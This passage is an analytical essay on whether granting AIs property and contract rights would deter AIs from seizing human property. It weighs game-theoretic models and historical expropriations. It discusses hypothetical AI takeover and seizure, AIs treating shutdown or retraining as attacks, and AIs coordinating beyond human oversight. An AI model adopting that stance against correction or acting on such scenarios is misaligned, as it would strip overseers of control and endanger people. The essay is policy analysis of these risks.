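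3. If some AIs seized human property, other owners would fear that they might be next.
4. The seizers would lose more from the resulting fall in work and investment than they had gained.
5. AIs have no workable way to keep property secure for themselves while excluding humans.

If all five premises hold, AIs would leave human property alone even when they could easily take it. They wouldn't need to like humans, share their values or have any use for their labour.

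Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska. He thinks the other forty-nine states leave it alone mainly because seizing a whole state's wealth would destroy trust in property everywhere. He acknowledges that this is a thought experiment. The states' restraint also has other explanations, since many Americans care about Alaskans and Alaskans would fight back.

The third premise needs the most explanation, because no AI can turn into a human. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan asked why a useful AI would see the fate of useless humans as a warning. Assadi answered that AIs go out of date. An older model that still earns wages will one day have only its savings, like the humans. A norm that lets the productive take from the unproductive therefore threatens every AI that expects to be replaced. The newest models may not be threatened themselves,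 but they employ or trade with older ones, which might strike or demand higher pay.

### When the threat would be enough

Nobody has measured any of this, but a simple condition shows what the argument requires. As an illustration, suppose some AIs can seize property worth G, after subtracting the cost of taking it. Let V be the value of the seizers' own future trade, d the share of it they lose if others withdraw, and p the chance that others do withdraw. The threat deters the seizure if

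G < p·d·V.

Suppose human property is worth 10 to the agents who might seize it, their future trade is worth 90, and they would lose 30% of that trade, or 27, if others withdrew from it. If p is the probability that others would withdraw, the threat of withdrawal deters seizure when 27p is greater than 10, which means p is above about 0.37.

The result depends heavily on how much humans own. Suppose d is 0.3, human property is worth 30, and the seizers' trade is worth 70. Even if withdrawal is certain, the seizers lose only 21, so seizure is profitable. At this value of d, the threat can't protect humans who own more than about 23% of the total. Retaliation by other AIs might therefore protect humans least in the early years, when humans still own most things. This is one argument for letting AIs acquire property early, provided they aren't yet strong enough to seize the rest.

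The threat to withdraw investment is at least credible, because an AI that expects to lose a factory does better not to build it. A boycott is harder to sustain, as Greif's merchants found, because each member gains by breaking it.

### Trade between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein also argue that AIs should have property and contract rights, but their argument rests on what AIs would lose by ending trade with humans. They model humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. The payoffs are those of the running example multiplied by a thousand, with attacking in place of defecting, so both players attack and get 1,000 each, whereas they would get 3,000 each if both ignored each other.

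A human attack includes switching an AI off or retraining it to have different goals, which its owner may legally do today. The threat of legal punishment therefore adds little deterrence, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A treaty not to attack doesn't help either, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger also fail, because they need later rounds in which to retaliate and a successful attack leaves none.

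Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs only a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make AIs work for them, but would have to leave them more than the 1,000 they would get from mutual attack. Humans would also need to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack yields 5,000, both conditions can be met. For example, the AIs could get 1,500 and the humans 3,500. If it yields 3,999, no division meets both conditions. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would honour a right that only costs them money.

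Contracts increase the total payoff. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade gives both sides 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. This calculation ignores discounting. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough, although Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just increase the number required. With one trade a day, both sides would have to value a payoff a year away at more than about 80% of the same payoff today. With one trade a year, the figure would be 99.94%. Peace therefore depends on trade being frequent, or valuable compared with what an attack would capture. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, which would make the condition much easier to meet.

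Even when trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because each side does best to attack if it expects the other to. If endless trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is at least 50% likely to trade. If endless trade is worth 14,000, 10% is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs legal rights would help here too, by signalling that humans intend to trade.

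#### What humans could still sell

Trade can protect humans only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think humans could still have something to offer long after AIs are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

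AIs short of computer chips might likewise hire humans for work that would otherwise tie up chips, because humans don't need chips to live. The argument reverses if AIs are short of energy, which humans also need. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would then do best to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

Assadi's argument is meant to hold even when human labour is worthless. It requires that AIs depend on one another, rather than on humans, and fear that seizing human property would lead to seizures from AIs too.

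### Could AIs take from humans without alarming each other?

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that last premise. They argue that AIs could take human property and still trust each other with their own, just as a person who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. If they are right, p is close to zero, and it makes no difference how much the AIs would lose from a withdrawal.

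Assadi's point about obsolescence answers this objection only if AIs take from everyone who has stopped being useful, which gives older models good reason to worry. An obsolete AI has no such reason if it knows that AIs take from humans because they are human. Rehm's simulated agents, for example, objected much more to an exile law when it named them as the victim than when it named someone else.

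Assadi also replies that most of the possible divisions in a society never lead to war, and that an economy full of mixed human and AI organisations would have many divisions besides the one between humans and AIs. He thinks that denying AIs rights would make the human–AI division more prominent, and points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. This is a reason to think AIs might not single out humans, but it doesn't show that they would suffer consequences if they did.

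Slavery is also evidence that a society can exploit one group while keeping property secure for others. In the American South, slaveholders enjoyed secure property for generations while the law let them own people who could own almost nothing themselves. White investors did not stop investing for fear that they would be enslaved next. Assadi can answer that enslaved people had never been owners under that law, so excluding them didn't break any established title, whereas humans would start out as owners. That difference is real, but the answer doesn't apply to the Cherokee, who did own property.

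Assadi's illustration also has a weakness. He borrows the logic of Martin Niemöller's poem about the Nazis, in which the speaker stays silent while they come for one group after another, until they come for him. The poem gives people good reason to fear being next, but it describes people who didn't act on that fear in time. If owners recognise the danger too late, it doesn't deter the first seizure.

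### Idle humans, copied AIs and chain reactions

Filan mainly objected that secure property matters because it encourages useful work, and idle humans do none. Taking their property would not reduce output directly, and they have no labour to withhold.

In Assadi's argument, the retaliation is multilateral because it comes from other AIs. He adds that weak groups have often inflicted heavy losses on the opponents who defeated them, and that humans could destroy things the AIs want. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would destroy valuable resources automatically after an AI takeover. Either form of destruction would reduce G, but AIs might be much better than humans at protecting equipment.

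Filan then asked why the strongest AIs would fear a strike. Suppose the newest models do 60% of all work and older ones do 40%. The newest could respond to a strike by killing the strikers and running copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors can't turn captured land into skilled workers that quickly. In the illustration above, if copies replaced half of the lost trade, d would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the threat would work only if p was above 0.74. The captured computers would also make seizure more tempting.

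Assadi replied that older AIs could wreck their computers before anyone captured the machines. He also suggested that small, cheap models may always be best for simple, repetitive work, in which case the conquerors would have to build new ones. The second reply seems stronger, because the first requires the older AIs to control the computers they run on, and Assadi and Filan agreed that nobody knows how easy those computers will be to destroy.

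Filan also worried about chain reactions. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of seizing something from humans even though it is a bad idea. If the AIs act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 39% with a hundred AIs and 92% with five hundred. Fear of losing trust can deter a first seizure, but once one happens, trust has already suffered and the other AIs have less reason to hold back. Similarly, a single mistake ends cooperation between two grim-trigger players.

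Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another. They would share an interest in this, but each would prefer to leave the work and the risk to others, like players in a public goods game.

### Better coordination, or no need for it

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have ways of cooperating that humans can't use. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for hidden plans, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. Humans probably couldn't tell an honest design for such an AI from one that would cheat them, so they would be left out.

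Assadi doubts that AIs could trust each other so completely. Today's neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. Perfectly rational parties can also fail to agree, because they have reasons to conceal what they know or can't guarantee that they will keep a deal later.

Both sides rely on analogies that are weaker than they first appear. Assadi points out that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better at coordinating than he is. But courts and police stronger than Amazon protect the seller, and humans might have no such protection from AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and predict that its human residents would soon be in charge. But humans, unlike mice, can understand laws, make offers and threaten to sue.

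Assadi said humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, while humans will always understand at least simple trades. Filan suggested, however, that AIs might make a leap in communication as large as the invention of language. He also pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying about the example they set for future AIs. Assadi answered that animals don't respect any rule against killing, and that most people have never considered how AIs might treat them.

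Better coordination could affect p in either direction. AIs that can read each other's intentions could confirm that a seizure will stop at humans, which would remove the fear that Assadi's argument relies on. They could also organise an effective boycott of anyone who robbed humans, but they would have little reason to if they knew they were safe themselves. Better coordination therefore seems more likely to weaken humans' protection than to strengthen it.

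The argument fails, as Assadi accepts, if one AI can do everything it needs alone, because it then has no trade to lose. In the model he uses, AI progress becomes explosive if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. He guesses that the chance of such an explosion is 5% to 10%, partly because the supply of chips could not grow as fast. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a single dominant AI plausible but hard to predict, and add that several AIs might merge or build a common successor. Assadi told AXRP that his personal guess for the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction is roughly 5% to 10% even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

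### Three historical cases

Assadi argues from history that expropriation usually harms the people who carry it out, but his best-known cases support this less than he suggests.

#### War Communism

Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, took grain from peasants by force and tried to abolish private trade. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people.

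The Russian Civil War was fought in the same years. For much of the war, the Bolsheviks had no access to Ukrainian grain or Baku oil, and foreign powers blockaded their ports. The economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison, who reconstructed Russia's national income from 1913 to 1928, found that the economy had held up better in the First World War than scholars had thought and did worse in the civil war. That timing fits both explanations. Historians also disagree about whether the policy was mainly a response to the war, as Maurice Dobb argued, or an attempt to put Marxist doctrine into practice, as Paul Craig Roberts did.

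Expropriation very probably caused some of the damage. Peasants who expected to lose their surplus had little reason to grow one, and in 1921 the government replaced the seizures with a tax and let peasants sell the rest. But the Bolsheviks had taken property from the people who grew the country's food. The case is evidence that robbing people harms the robbers when they need their victims' work, and idle humans by definition do no such work. The Bolsheviks also won the war and kept power, so by their own standards the seizures may have been worthwhile.

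#### The Cherokee

Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged the Cherokee to take up intensive farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. By the late 1820s they had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. The federal government later promised $5 million for the land in a treaty that the Cherokee government rejected. In 1838 the federal government removed most of the Cherokee by force anyway, and thousands died.

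Assadi argues that removal was irrational for the United States. He blames it on Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out, and says that other tribes became less willing to negotiate and more willing to fight. The Seminoles of Florida resisted removal in a war that lasted from 1835 to 1842 and cost the United States tens of millions of dollars.

But most of this cost fell on people other than those who gained. In *Unworthy Republic* (2020), the historian Claudio Saunt stresses the role of southern planters who wanted land for cotton and the northern financiers who backed them. Georgia gave away Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery in 1832, six years before the main removal. A family that won a farm profited greatly from the seizure, while taxpayers across the country paid for the wars.

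This case fits the hen-and-eggs objection well. The Cherokee owned property, had treaties with the United States and had won in its highest court. White Americans could see all this, but race separated them from the Cherokee clearly enough to keep p low. They did not conclude that their own farms were at risk, and they rushed to buy land in the 1830s.

#### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. The island's people had been isolated for about 10,000 years and had much simpler technology than the British settlers who arrived in 1803. He says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. He thinks the situation between AIs and humans would be different, because the gap between them would open gradually and they would already share a legal system.

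Historians dispute his account of the negotiations. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), Henry Reynolds argues that the Tasmanians fought an effective guerrilla war and that the survivors then left for Flinders Island under an agreement. They had killed more than 200 colonists. In 1830, when the governor sent some 2,200 men across the island to drive them out of the settled districts, the force captured only two people. In 1846, exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country freely under an agreement and had kept their side of it. By 1847 only 47 of the exiles were left. (Tasmanian Aboriginal people survive today, many of them descended from women who had lived with sealers on nearby islands.)

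If Reynolds is right, the two sides could communicate well enough to make a bargain, but the Tasmanians could not make the British keep it once they had laid down their arms. Their retaliation had harmed the colonists, who responded by removing them rather than leaving them in peace. The settlers' own land titles remained secure throughout, as those of white Georgians did.

### Taxes instead of seizure

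Total expropriation is an extreme case, and Assadi points out that conquerors have often stopped short of it. The Mongols considered turning conquered Chinese farmland into pasture, but an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. This example is reassuring about extermination but not about partial expropriation, since the farmers were still taxed.

Partial expropriation is harder to deter than full expropriation because it causes less alarm. Governments already tax property, owners can plan for a predictable bill, and an AI that sees humans pay a tax has little reason to expect that it will lose everything. In the illustration above, seizing all 10 units of human property was unprofitable if p was above 0.37. Suppose instead that a tax takes 2 units, and that a withdrawal in response would cost the AIs 4% of their trade rather than 30%. The threat of withdrawal then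 deters the tax only if p is above 0.56. If the withdrawal would cost them 2%, the threat fails whatever the value of p. Repeated taxes can also add up. A wealth tax of 5% a year leaves 36% of the original wealth after twenty years if the wealth doesn't otherwise grow.

The victims also have less reason to fight. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning everything that remains. Each side can therefore expect 40% from a war, and both would do better to agree on a division. If the AIs instead have a 90% chance of winning, they can expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%. Humans who own half of everything would then do better to give up any amount that leaves them more than 8% than to fight. The threat of war can save humans from losing everything but still leave them with very little.

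#### Humans taxing AIs

At first, humans may be the ones taxing AIs. Filan suspected that AI property rights would amount to a disguised pause in AI development, because no company would pay to train an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi first answered that companies could train AIs that choose to hand over their earnings, giving companies a commercial reason to make AIs share their creators' goals. Filan replied that a company able to do this could train AIs to do whatever it wanted and wouldn't need property rights for protection. Assadi expects that control to weaken as later AIs' values drift.

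His other answer was a compromise in which the law gives the developer a share of the AI's earnings, much like a tax. Suppose an AI costs 100 to train and will earn 150 over its working life. The developer needs at least two-thirds of the earnings to break even, so the AI keeps at most a third. If the developer takes a larger share, the AI loses less by rebelling.

AIs could also respond by working less or by moving to a country with lower taxes, which may require little more than copying a file. Salib and Goldstein note that governments rarely impose extortionate taxes on foreign companies and resident non-citizens, even though neither can vote, because doing so would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. But this restraint has limits. The selfish ruler in McGuire and Olson's model also wants his subjects to prosper, and he still takes half of what they produce.

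#### AIs taxing humans

AIs can copy themselves, so if they could vote, they might soon outnumber human voters. Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, though they take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. An AI majority would face much the same choice as Californians did over Proposition 40, with few owners and many potential beneficiaries.

The two restraints on a selfish majority in McGuire and Olson's model would be weaker if AIs taxed humans. AIs would not pay a tax that applied only to humans, and humans who live off income from their property have no work to cut back. These humans could still spend their wealth, hide it or move it abroad, but they couldn't move their land.

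A tax on everyone who lives on savings would also fall on obsolete AIs, and on any AI that expects to become obsolete, so humans would have more allies in voting against it. A law that required taxes to treat human and AI owners alike might therefore be safer for humans than a promise of low rates, because some AIs would want to keep the law.
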